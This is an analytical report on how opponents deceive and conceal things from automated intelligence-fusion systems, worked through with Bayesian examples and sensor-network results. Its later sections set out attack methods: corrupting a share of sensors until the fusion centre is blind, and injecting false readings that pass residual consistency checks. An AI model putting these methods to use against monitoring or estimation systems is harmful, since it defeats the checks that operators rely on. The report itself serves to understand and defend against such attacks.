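# Deception and concealment against automated intelligence-fusion systems

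## What fusion systems estimate and how an opponent can interfere

Information fusion means combining observations and reports from several sources into one estimate of a situation. Staff at a military headquarters do it by hand when they combine a radar track, an aerial photograph and a patrol's radio message to mark an enemy unit on the map. A fusion system is a computer program that does some or all of this work. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) defines the field as combining data to estimate the states of entities, where an entity can be anything one might reason about, however abstract.

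Many fusion systems work in settings where nobody gains from their mistakes. A car that merges camera and radar readings has to handle fog and glare, but these are not deliberate attempts to mislead it. In war, the observed side gains a great deal from a wrong estimate and usually knows it is being watched. Military writers call the observing side Blue and its opponent Red.

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes a battle that a fusion system might have to follow. Blue, an infantry company, must protect four buildings in a city. Red has 20 to 40 teams of about three fighters each and can attack all four buildings or send every team against one. Most Red teams are out of sight at any moment. Blue's commander wants to know where they are and which building they will attack.

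### What goes in and what comes out

The usual terms for fusion outputs come from a model drawn up in the late 1980s by the data-fusion group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department committee. The model sorts fusion tasks into numbered levels. Level 0 deals with signals, such as separating one transmitter's pulses from another's. Level 1 estimates individual things, for example that a vehicle is at a particular crossroads, heading east. Level 2, situation assessment, estimates how things relate to one another, for example that six teams belong together and are setting an ambush. Level 3, impact assessment, estimates courses of action and their outcomes, for example that the six teams will attack the north building within the hour and Blue will lose it.

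Kott and Milks separate Level 2 from Level 3 by time in a battlefield system. Their Level 2 output is the present situation, meaning Red's actual positions (including hidden ones), its current intent, and any deception it may be carrying out. Their Level 3 output is Red's future positions, movements, firefights and changes of intent. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004) acknowledge in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* that people often disagree about where estimating a state stops and predicting one begins. Intent is clearly hard to classify, because a claim about what Red wants now matters to Blue mostly as a forecast. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes in concurrent use, and in some of them "Level 2" has nothing to do with situations.

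The levels also do not form a pipeline. Steinberg and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a sequence and point out that a machine-learning method may infer a situation directly from raw measurements. An opponent can therefore corrupt an estimate of intent without first corrupting any estimate of position, for example with a single forged order that Blue intercepts.

Kott and Milks separate inputs that Red can hardly affect from those it can distort. The safer group includes Blue's own composition, plan and current positions, detailed maps, the locations of markets and places of worship, and records of past incidents such as roadside bombs. The exposed group includes sightings of Red, reports of fire from Red, beliefs about Red's tactics and preferences, and estimates of its strength, morale and intent. Almost everything Blue most wants to know therefore depends on the exposed inputs.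 The safer inputs help mainly by ruling out possibilities. For example, a map can show that a vehicle could not have used a reported route.

The record of past incidents, which is in the safer group, looks less safe over a longer period, because Red's own actions produced it and a patient opponent can shape it deliberately. *Deception 101* (Caddell, 2004) uses the term "conditioning" for repeating what look like hostile preparations until the observer stops reacting. It notes that both the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Falklands War of 1982 began under cover of exercises that resembled earlier, harmless ones.

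### Where the opponent enters

Kott and Milks write the whole process as a chain of functions. Call the true state of the world S. A deceiver D disguises or corrupts part of what there is to see. An observer R, which may be a sensor or a soldier, reports on what remains. The fusion function F turns the reports into an estimate S′:

S′ = F(R(D(S)))

Suppose eight Red teams wait near the north building and two near the south building. The eight stay indoors and keep off the radio, while the two in the south fire from one window after another (D). Blue's patrols report heavy fire in the south and quiet in the north, with the usual delays and errors (R). The system combines the reports and places Red's main force in the south (F). The error in this estimate, which Kott and Milks write as |S − S′|, is large, although F may have handled every report correctly.

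They conclude that no accuracy figure can describe a fusion system alone. The error depends as much on the skill of D and R as on the quality of F, so a system that estimates well against one deceiver can fail against another. Both had a practical interest in the problem because they had run experiments for RAID, a US defence research programme on anticipating enemy actions in urban combat.

The formula simplifies practice by placing all of Red's interference between the world and the observer. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) lists channels that do not fit there: officials' public statements, leaks to journalists, double agents, and false signals aimed at technical sensors. A double agent, for example, is part of R. Red can also change S itself by actually moving troops in order to mislead. D is best read as shorthand for everything Red does to alter what reaches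 F.

Deception doctrine describes the same chain from the deceiver's side. The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls any path by which information reaches an enemy commander a conduit, and any point on that path that aggregates, synthesises or slants the information a filter. A fusion system is a filter in this sense. The manual stresses that the target is the commander and the aim is a specific action or inaction. A false belief that changes no decision has no value to the planner. Red therefore does not need to corrupt Blue's whole picture. If Red's aim is to keep Blue's reserve in the south for two more hours, it can succeed even if the rest of Blue's map is accurate. A measure of average error across the map could miss this failure entirely.

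### Concealment, deception, hiding and showing

Intelligence services speak of "denial and deception". Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, defines denial as activity that eliminates or weakens the other side's ability to collect intelligence. Concealment is a plainer word for denial. Red keeps true evidence from reaching Blue, for example by covering a gun with a net or switching off a radio. Bruce defines deception as putting information into intelligence channels to influence the judgements of analysts and their readers. That information may be false, misleading or, in his phrase, "true but tailored".

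An opponent can deceive a fusion system with true information. Caddell distinguishes fabrication, which is making false information, from manipulation, which is presenting true information out of context. During the petrol shortages of the 1970s, for example, some carmakers advertised how far their less economical cars could go compared with smaller, more economical ones, but left out that the less economical cars had much bigger tanks. A Red commander can do the same by letting Blue watch real lorries drive south by day while others drive north by night. Every sighting is accurate, so a defence that grades each report for truthfulness would pass them all. Blue is misled because it sees only some of the movements. Caddell also requires deception to be intentional and to seek an advantage, which excludes honest mistakes.

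The deception scholar Barton Whaley sorted the methods differently, into six tricks that each either hide the real or show the false, according to a summary of his 1982 theory by EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation. Masking, for instance, makes a real thing invisible, and repackaging disguises it as something else. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) makes the same distinction, using the terms dissimulation and simulation, and adds that deception can succeed without an explicit lie. Whaley counts hiding as part of deception, whereas intelligence services list denial separately, so a camouflaged gun may be "deception" in one text and "concealment" in another. Separate terms are more useful for fusion because a missing report affects an estimate differently from a planted one.

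Real operations mix the two. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, for its leaders to use in a nuclear war. Bruce recounts that the builders hid the bunkers from American overhead reconnaissance by making the sites look like research facilities. A US Air Force group exposed the disguise only in the early 1980s, by comparing ten years of images for changes and anomalies. Caddell describes a subtler mixture. A dummy tank standing in the open invites suspicion, so the deceiver covers it with camouflage that looks like a real attempt to hide it but is poor enough for an analyst to see through. An analyst who takes signs of hiding as proof that something valuable lies underneath will mistake the dummy for a real tank.

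Decoys and feints are two kinds of showing. A decoy is an object or signal that imitates a real asset. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies set out dummy tanks, aircraft and landing craft in England and broadcast radio traffic for units that did not exist. A feint uses real forces, which move or attack to draw attention from the main effort. (The US Army uses "feint" only for actions that make contact with the enemy and calls a show of force without contact a "demonstration". This report calls both feints because both put real troops in front of Blue's sensors.) Decoys and feints cause errors at different levels of the JDL model. A decoy causes a Level 1 error, such as detecting a tank where there is none, which a better sensor may well correct. A feint leaves Level 1 correct, since the troops are where they seem to be, but the system misjudges their purpose, and better sensors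 do little to prevent that.

### How evidence changes the odds

Many fusion methods rest on Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Analysts who score evidence against a list of rival explanations, as in the technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, do something similar without the arithmetic. The rule is simplest in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

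The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose Blue thinks the south building is three times as likely a target as the north, so the odds for the north are 1 to 3. A drone then reports Red teams moving north, and under Blue's model such a report is six times as probable if the target is the north building as it is if the target is the south. The new odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, or 2 to 1 for the north, a probability of two thirds. A second report multiplies the odds again, provided its errors are independent of the first report's.

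The factor of six in this calculation depends on assumptions about how often the drone errs and how Red behaves before an attack. If Red has sent a few teams north to be seen, the drone's report is accurate and the multiplication is correct, but the factor of six is wrong.

The prior odds also matter to a deceiver. Heuer's main conclusion is that it is far easier to mislead people by reinforcing what they already believe than by changing their minds. Normandy is again the standard example. The Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais, and the Allied deception reinforced that expectation. Heuer drew mostly on laboratory experiments, and he admits how hard it is to show that this tendency caused any particular historical blunder. But part of the effect follows from Bayes' rule itself, so even a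 machine that applies the rule perfectly is exposed to it. Suppose Blue starts at 3 to 1 for an attack in the south. If Red plans to attack in the north, Blue already favors the wrong direction, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 will move it to 9 to 1. If Red plans to attack in the south, it needs evidence three times as strong, a ratio of 9, just to move Blue to 3 to 1 for the north.

### Why deception differs from noise

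*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) lists two separate problems with battlefield information. Observations arrive late, incomplete and often wrong, and an intelligent opponent continuously and deliberately conceals and deceives. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, illustrated this difference with two devils, in a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*. The Manichaean devil has "refined malice" and will bluff to win, while the Augustinian devil is difficult but stupid. Noise is like the Augustinian devil, because when a faulty sensor misplaces a vehicle, nobody has chosen the error to hurt Blue most.

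Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 25 independent position reports has a typical error of 100 metres, centred on the truth, the average has a typical error of 100/√25, or 20 metres. But if Red silences its real headquarters and sets up a decoy transmitter a kilometre away, all 25 reports centre on the decoy. The average falls within about 20 metres of the decoy, so the system gives a position that is about a kilometre wrong, with a 20-metre margin of error. Another hundred reports would narrow that margin without correcting the one-kilometre error.

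Heuer defines bias as error that runs consistently and predictably in one direction. A deceiver imposes a bias and chooses its direction. Kott and Milks add that Red can partly predict the wrong conclusion it induces. This may account for most of the damage, because Red can plan its attack around where Blue's reserve will be waiting, which it could not do if Blue's error were random.

The US Army distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity, by giving the enemy several plausible courses of action to worry about, from deception that decreases it and leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". The first kind spreads the probability in an estimate over more possibilities, and the second concentrates it on a wrong one. Caddell's example of the first is the presence of Japanese ambassadors in Washington before Pearl Harbor, whose continuing talks kept peaceful explanations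 of Tokyo's conduct plausible. Poor sensors can produce a similarly spread-out estimate, so Blue cannot tell from the spread alone whether the cause is deception or poor sensors.

The difference between sensor faults and deception matters most when sources agree. Three sensors with independent faults will rarely make the same mistake, so a fusion system rightly treats their agreement as strong evidence. But the US Army's manual tells deception planners to send the same story through several conduits and to surround each false sign with the minor activity that would normally go with it. If three reports each carry a likelihood ratio of 6 and the system treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 216, even though all three may come from one decoy.

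Red still has limited control over which error Blue makes. Its signals have to reach a channel that Blue watches, its real activity keeps producing evidence against the false story, and any team it sends on a feint is unavailable for the main attack. Heuer observes that deception planners tend to overestimate how clear their message is because they know what to look for, while the target may miss the clues or give weight to something the planners never considered.

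## How hidden and planted evidence changes an estimate

Suppose Red will attack a town by the left road or the right road, and Blue has no reason to think either more likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Blue has several observers. An honest observer reports "left" with probability 0.8 if the attack is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. One "left" report from an honest observer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.8.

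Now three observers report "left". If their errors are independent, the probability that all three report "left" is 0.8³ = 0.512 when the attack is on the left and 0.2³ = 0.008 when it is on the right. The ratio is 64, so the probability of left is 64/65, or about 0.985. Blue could reasonably send its whole reserve to the left road at that probability.

### Agreement that one plan can produce

Red now has a deception plan, which it runs in 30% of its attacks on the right. It sends lorries and radio transmitters up the left road, where Blue's observers will notice them. The plan works with probability 0.9, in which case every observer reports "left". If it fails, the observers report as they would have without it. Red runs no deception when it attacks on the left.

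If the attack is on the left, nothing has changed, and three "left" reports still have probability 0.512. If the attack is on the right, they can arise in two ways. A working deception, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, produces them every time. In the other 73% of cases the observers are undeceived, and all three are mistaken with probability 0.008. Adding the two gives

P(three "left" reports | right) = 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.008 = 0.276

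The likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.276, or about 1.86, where Blue had been using 64. The probability of left is 0.65.

The gap is wider with six unanimous reports. If the attack were on the left, six honest observers would all report "left" with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.262. If it were on the right, the probability of six "left" reports would be 0.270, nearly all of it from the deception. The ratio of these probabilities is now slightly below 1, so the probability that the attack is on the left is 0.49. A system that assumes the reports are independent multiplies six likelihood ratios of 4 and gets 0.9998.

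| Unanimous "left" reports | Probability of left, assuming independence | Probability of left, allowing for deception | Probability that a deception produced the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The third column falls after two reports because honest observers make mistakes. Each further "left" report is only 80% likely if the attack really is on the left, but certain if a deception is working. Each one therefore multiplies the odds of a real left attack, relative to a deception, by 0.8. When one deception could influence all the sources, their agreement is weak evidence for what they report, and enough agreement becomes evidence of the deception. The arithmetic is the same whether Red fools honest observers or feeds readings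 through sensors it has compromised.

Better eyesight or optics can raise Blue's probability for the left to at most 0.79. Even if honest observers never erred, three "left" reports would have probability 1 on the left and 0.27 on the right, which gives 0.79. The remaining doubt is about Red's plan.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall with no deceiver involved. In one example, a police line-up, they estimated from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assumed that a few line-ups are biased, and that in those 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous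 witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The bias rates are assumptions, but the curve keeps the same shape across a wide range of them.

In the line-up example, confidence that the suspect is guilty falls only towards 50%, because bias is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. In the two-road example, confidence that Red is attacking on the left falls below 50%, because Red deceives only when it is attacking on the right, so evidence of deception is also evidence of an attack on the right.

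Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule in the Talmud that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if they condemned him unanimously. Dissent has a similarly strong effect in the two-road example. If five observers report "left" and one reports "right", the probability of left rises from 0.49 to 0.997, because a working deception would have made all six report "left". But trusting a five-to-one split is a bad rule against an adaptive opponent. Once Red learns that Blue uses it, Red can arrange for one observer to see the real column.

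Asking which sources a single plan could reach is safer. Suppose three observers on the left road have reported "left" and Blue wants a fourth report. Another report of "left" from the same road lowers the probability of left from 0.65 to 0.60. The same report from a source that Red's plan cannot reach, also with 0.8 accuracy, raises it to 0.88, and that source's likelihood ratio stays at 4 however often Red deceives.

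*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes the opposite case. If two independent witnesses tell the same unusual story, their accounts together can carry more weight than the sum of what each carries alone, because two separate liars would seldom invent the same odd details. This argument requires that the witnesses would lie independently as well as observe independently, which is not true if a deception staff has briefed them both.

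### Reports with one origin

Sources can also agree simply because they repeat each other. If three "left" reports all come from one drone photograph, Blue has only one observation, with a ratio of 4, and the probability of left is 0.80. Counting the copies as three observations again gives 0.985, even though no source has lied.

Engineers who build sensor networks know this error well. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) describes it as unknowingly using the same data many times, because the data either travelled by several paths or went round a loop. For instance, a patrol reports a sighting to battalion, the sighting comes back in the evening summary, and the patrol reads it as confirmation. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls the result "rumor propagation", or data incest, and notes that it eventually leaves the whole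 network overconfident and wrong. The exact remedy is to track the pedigree of every item, so that each node can remove the information it already shares with its neighbour before combining the data.

Many reports fall between a copy and an independent observation. Three analysts who read the same photograph separately, for example, share its faults but not each other's mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source count as when each report alone is right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between one report's being right and another's being right. The three reports count as three independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at 1. At 0.3, the second report adds about half an independent report and the third adds less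 than a fifth.

For numerical measurements with normally distributed errors there is a standard formula. If any two of m reports have correlation ρ between their errors, together they are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives this for reports drawn from a shared piece of evidence and then measures the damage from ignoring it. He had a small language model read fictional company memos and estimate revenue, and he combined the estimates as though they were independent. With one reading of a memo, the combined 95% interval contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo it did so 26% of the time.

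Blue cannot fix this by studying the wording of the reports. Bara proves this with two identical reports, each 70% accurate. The probability that their claim is true is 0.70 if one is a copy and 0.845 if they are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so any single estimate based on it is off by at least 0.07 in one of them. Blue needs to know where the reports came from, which a deceiver has every reason to falsify. It is also easy to make copies look like separate sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models as judges of news, and some accepted three copies of a story far more readily when the copies carried three outlets' names instead of one.

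Treating every suspected copy as a duplicate is also an error. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) separates doubt about whether a source is right from doubt about which reports are distinct observations, and notes that mistaking a new observation for a relayed one discards evidence. Red can gain from either mistake, by passing one story through five channels so that it looks like separate observations, or by making an honest warning look like a relayed report.

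When the correlations between estimates' errors are unknown, engineers often combine the estimates using covariance intersection, which stays valid whatever those correlations are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says this method sacrifices a modest amount of precision. It also recommends checking whether a filter's actual errors are as large as the filter predicts, since persistent discrepancies suggest an overlooked correlation.

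Neither measure deals with deception. Covariance intersection assumes that each input's stated error is accurate, and a steady decoy produces measurements that agree with the filter's predictions. Even the harshest correction for copying treats a group of reports as one honest report, which gives a ratio of 4 on the two roads. A single "left" report that Red may have induced gives a ratio of only 1.9, and six of them together count slightly against the left road.

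### When silence counts

Concealment leaves Blue with missing reports. Suppose a watcher beside the left road radios in only if she sees an assault force there. Like the other observers, she would report one with probability 0.8 if the attack is coming on the left, and with probability 0.2 if it is coming on the right and she mistakes other traffic for it. Her silence therefore has probability 0.2 if the attack is coming on the left and 0.8 if it is coming on the right. That is a ratio of 1/4, so hearing nothing from her lowers Blue's probability of an attack on the left from 0.5 to 0.2.

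This is the ordinary treatment of a negative sensor reading. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the general form. If the sensor detects a real target with probability Pd and raises a false alarm with probability Pfa, then after a negative reading

P(target present) = (1 − Pd) × prior / [(1 − Pd) × prior + (1 − Pfa) × (1 − prior)]

So silence counts against a hypothesis only as far as the sensor would have spoken up had the hypothesis been true. Suppose Red jams the watcher's radio every night, whatever it is planning. Silence is now certain either way, the ratio is 1, and the probability of left stays at 0.5. If her radio gets through half the time, silence has probability 0.6 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and the answer is 0.4. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) derives the same ratio for forecasters whose colleagues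 may or may not disclose that they agree:

(1 − qα) / (1 − (1 − q)α)

Here q is the accuracy of the hidden report, and α is the chance that it would have come out. When α = 0, the ratio is 1, so silence carries no information.

Silence from several watchers is weaker evidence than it seems if the same jammer could be blocking them all. Three silences would lower the probability of left to 0.015 if all three radios were working. If one jammer covers all three watchers and is on half the time, the probability after three silences is 0.4, the same as after one.

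If Red instead jams only when it is attacking on the left, silence is certain before a left attack and has probability 0.8 before a right one, so silence raises the probability of a left attack to 0.56. Selective concealment is therefore evidence of what it hides, provided Blue knows the pattern. Blue learns more if it can also detect the jamming. If Red jams on 90% of the nights before a left attack and 10% of the nights before a right one, hearing the jammer raises the probability of a left attack to 0.9. *Jamming as Information* (2008), a mathematical paper on radar jamming, concludes that an air force that jams every day for a year gives away less than one that jams only when its bombers are coming. Jamming every day is the conditioning that Caddell describes, applied to concealment.

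Tracking systems have a method for handling places their sensors cannot observe. In *Resource-Constrained Adaptive Search and Tracking for Sparse Dynamic Targets* (2014), when a location falls in a blind spot of the radar beam, the tracker carries its prediction forward and ignores the missing detection. But the method assumes that the user knows in advance which locations are visible. If an opponent hides under camouflage netting in a place Blue thinks it can see, the tracker treats the missing detection as evidence that the place is empty.

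### Incompetent sources and deceptive ones

A source can be wrong because it is incompetent or because it is lying, and Blue should correct for each differently. A report from an observer who guesses at random has a likelihood ratio of 1, so Blue should ignore it. A report from a known liar is informative, since Blue can believe the opposite. Blue usually has to weigh both possibilities, and agreement between observers helps to tell them apart. Three guessers all report "left" one time in eight. Three observers targeted by Red's plan do so at least nine times in ten, so unanimity favours deception over incompetence by about 7 to 1.

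A calculation can allow for deception by attaching a probability of deception to each item of evidence. Wilson and Duncan propose this for a Bayesian version of the analysts' technique in *A Multinomial-Dirichlet Model for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, though they only sketch the idea and don't work through a case. Such a model can have the right rate of deception and still be badly overconfident if it treats deceptions as independent when a single plan could cause them all. Suppose that in a right attack each observer on the two roads independently has a 27% chance of being deceived. Three unanimous reports then give a probability of 0.88 for a left attack and six give 0.98, so agreement again strengthens the estimate. The earlier 0.49 came entirely from letting one plan deceive all the observers at once.

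*Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each effect. The network follows a common design in which the state of the world influences every report and a separate yes-or-no variable for deception influences only the reports from suspect sources. Each suspect source's table has separate entries for honest error and for lying, so the model can raise its probability of deception without treating any source as incompetent.

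They then asked 180 people in an online experiment to reason through a police case. Participants were told to start with a 10% probability that a suspect was the mob's hitman. Two inspectors had investigated, each of whom was right 95% of the time when honest. There was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied. Participants first heard from the inspectors, who agreed that the suspect was the hitman, agreed that he was not, or contradicted each other. They then heard from a forensic expert and finally an eyewitness, neither of whom was under suspicion. At each stage, participants estimated the probability that the suspect was the hitman and the probability that the inspectors were corrupt. The researchers compared these answers with those of a network fitted to each participant's own starting figures.

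With the stated figures, Bayes' rule gives results few people would guess. If both inspectors name the suspect as the hitman, the probability that they are corrupt should rise from 10% to 52%, because honest inspectors would rarely both say something so unlikely. If both clear him, it should fall to about 1%, because honest inspectors would be expected to clear him. If they contradict each other, it should be zero, because two informed liars would tell the same lie.

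Participants did badly on all three. When the inspectors cleared the suspect, participants became more suspicious of the inspectors. Only 10% correctly answered that suspicion should go down, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. When the inspectors named the suspect, suspicion of them rose too little. When the inspectors contradicted each other, the average estimate that they were corrupt was still 25%. Pilditch and colleagues attribute much of this to base-rate neglect, meaning that participants paid too little attention to how likely the reported claim was to begin with.

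The independent witnesses helped. After the expert and the eyewitness had spoken, between 56% and 77% of participants correctly judged the direction in which suspicion should change, although their numerical estimates were still off. This fits the two-road calculation, in which the source outside the plan accounted for most of the change in the estimate.

The experiment does not show how intelligence analysts would perform, because its participants were members of the public who spent about nine minutes on the task. The deceivers were also unusually simple. A real double agent passes on much true information to keep his credibility, and a deception staff can script disagreements between its own agents, so contradictions between reports are much weaker evidence than they were in the experiment. The network can represent such deceivers, but someone has to supply new entries for lying.

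### The assumed rate of deception

The 30% in the two-road example, the share of attacks on the right in which Red runs its plan, was also an assumption. The table below repeats the calculation for other shares, still assuming that the plan works nine times in ten.

| Assumed rate of deception | Probability of left after three "left" reports | Probability of left after six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.985 | 0.9998 |
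| 1% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Even a 1% deception rate removes most of what the fourth, fifth and sixth reports seemed to add. After six reports, the estimate switches from left to right at a rate of about 29%, and it is hard to imagine what evidence Blue could use to determine whether the true rate is 20% or 40%. There are few comparable cases from past wars, and undiscovered deceptions are missing from the record. Red also sets the rate and can change it. Gunn and colleagues faced the same lack of data on biased line-ups and plotted curves for several assumed rates, which seems the honest way to present such a result.

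The estimate depends on the pattern of deception as well as its frequency. Three "left" reports at the 30% deception rate give an estimate of 0.58 instead of 0.65 if Red is equally likely to reverse the plan when it attacks on the left, making every observer report "right".

Assuming a high rate of deception to be safe can cause false alarms. If the attack really is on the left, six honest observers will all say so 26% of the time, and a Blue that assumes a 30% rate will then lean very slightly to the right. Analysts who list deception among their hypotheses run the same risk.

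The estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion show how having recently been fooled can affect the rate of concealment that analysts assume. Iraq did make sophisticated efforts to hide or disguise its activities, according to the report of the US commission on the intelligence failure. Dawn's *How proof became a burden* recounts that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected and revealed secret weapons programmes that inspectors and intelligence agencies had missed. They had been fooled twice, and in Dawn's account this shifted the burden of proof. Kamal had also told them that Iraq had destroyed its usable stocks.

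*Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*, in The American Conservative, quotes a Washington Post summary saying the commission found that leading analysts accepted evidence of illegal weapons at face value and dismissed contrary evidence as skilful Iraqi deception. Analysts can be right to treat a lack of evidence as uninformative when concealment is good enough. But these analysts were suspicious only of evidence against the weapons' existence, and new evidence can raise an estimate made that way but cannot lower it.

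## When the opponent controls or feeds some of the sensors

In the two-road example, a successful deception fooled every observer at once. Red can often reach only some of them. It may bribe one scout, break into one radar's computer, or set up a decoy that only two of Blue's drones will fly over. The damage depends on how many sensors Red reaches, what it knows, and how Blue combines the reports.

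### Yes-or-no sensors that lie

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may misbehave in any way, including by lying to order. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, worked out what Byzantine sensors do to a simple fusion system, in which each sensor decides whether a signal is present and sends a one-bit answer to a fusion centre. The two-road observers, who are right with probability 0.8 when honest, fit this design. Now suppose that a fraction a of the observers report the opposite of what they see, and Blue does not know which ones. For an observer picked at random,

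P("left" report | left attack) = (1 − a) × 0.8 + a × 0.2

P("left" report | right attack) = (1 − a) × 0.2 + a × 0.8

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gap of (1 − 2a) × 0.6. For any sensor with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the gap shrinks from d − f to (1 − 2a)(d − f). When a is one half, the gap is zero, so a "left" report is equally likely whichever road Red takes. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and Blue has only its prior odds to go by. Kailkhura and colleagues call such a fusion centre blind.

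If a fifth of the observers in a large network are corrupted, Blue needs about three times as many observers to match the low error rate of an uncorrupted network. If two fifths are corrupted, Blue needs about 30 times as many.

Observers who flip what they see are clumsy liars, because one who misreads the road and then flips the reading tells the truth by accident. Here that happens 20% of the time. A corrupted observer who knows Red's plan never makes this mistake. He always reports "right" before a left attack and "left" before a right one. Blue is blind when the two probabilities match:

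(1 − a) × 0.8 = (1 − a) × 0.2 + a

This gives a = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The table shows how many "left" reports Blue should expect from 100 observers.

| Corrupted observers | They flip what they see: left attack / right attack | They know the truth: left attack / right attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| 10 | 74 / 26 | 72 / 28 |
| 20 | 68 / 32 | 64 / 36 |
| 30 | 62 / 38 | 56 / 44 |
| 37.5 | 57.5 / 42.5 | 50 / 50 |
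| 50 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |

A rule that counts the reports favoring the left and chooses the left if there are 50 or more will rarely fail with 20 informed liars. *The Internet of Things* (2018) describes such a rule, with a threshold that depends on the prior odds and the share of liars to be tolerated.

Kailkhura and colleagues assume that corrupted sensors know only what they sense themselves, and they call it unrealistic to assume, as some earlier work does, that these sensors know the truth. Their assumption seems right for a radio network in which attacker and defender both listen for somebody else's signal. But a Red commander knows which road the attack will take, so 0.375 is the more realistic threshold for military deception. The general formula for this threshold is (d − f)/(1 + d − f), which falls quickly as honest sensors get worse. Red needs 47% of the sensors when the honest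 ones have detection and false-alarm rates of 0.95 and 0.05, but only one in six when those rates are 0.6 and 0.4.

In the last row of the table, the informed liars lie so often that the reports point the wrong way, and a Blue that knew this could reverse them. A careful Red lies less often. In Kailkhura and colleagues' model, an attacker who holds 60% of the sensors can blind Blue by flipping five reports in six. The best lie also depends on what Blue already believes. If Blue thinks a left attack is more than four times as likely as a right one, a corrupted observer without inside knowledge should flip only his "left" readings and pass on every "right". At those odds a "right" reading is probably wrong, so Red gains by passing it on unchanged.

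Counting corrupted sensors can understate the danger if reports travel through relays. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) points out that in a branching network a malicious node can alter decisions from a large part of the network. If 30 observers report through three relays, ten to each, an opponent who takes over two relays can write 20 of the 30 reports without compromising any observer.

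### False readings that fit together

Position estimates usually combine numbers, and many fusion systems relate the numbers to the situation by a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, e is the list of sensor errors, and H is a table of numbers that relates each reading to the state. Suppose two Red vehicles, A and B, are on a straight road. Sensors 1 and 2 measure how far A and B, respectively, are from a bridge, and sensor 3 measures the gap between them. If A is at 2 km and B at 5 km, the readings are 2, 5 and 3.

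The system has three readings for two unknowns, so it uses the extra reading to check consistency. It finds the positions x̂ that best fit the readings by least squares, and raises an alarm if the residual, the remaining misfit z − Hx̂, is too large. If Red changes only sensor 2's reading, to 6, the best fit puts A at 2.33 km and B at 5.67 km and differs from every reading by a third of a kilometre. With sensors accurate to ten metres, that sets off the alarm. But if Red also changes sensor 3's reading to 4, all three readings fit perfectly with B at 6 km, so there is no alarm.

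Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. They were studying the software that grid control centres use to work out the state of a network from its meters. Let c be the error Red wants in the estimate. Red adds Hc to the readings. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more precise sensors. Putting z + Hc in place of z gives

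(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual is unchanged, so adjusting the alarm threshold can't help. The altered readings are what uncompromised sensors would have sent if the state had been x + c. A consistency check only shows Blue whether one situation could account for all the readings.

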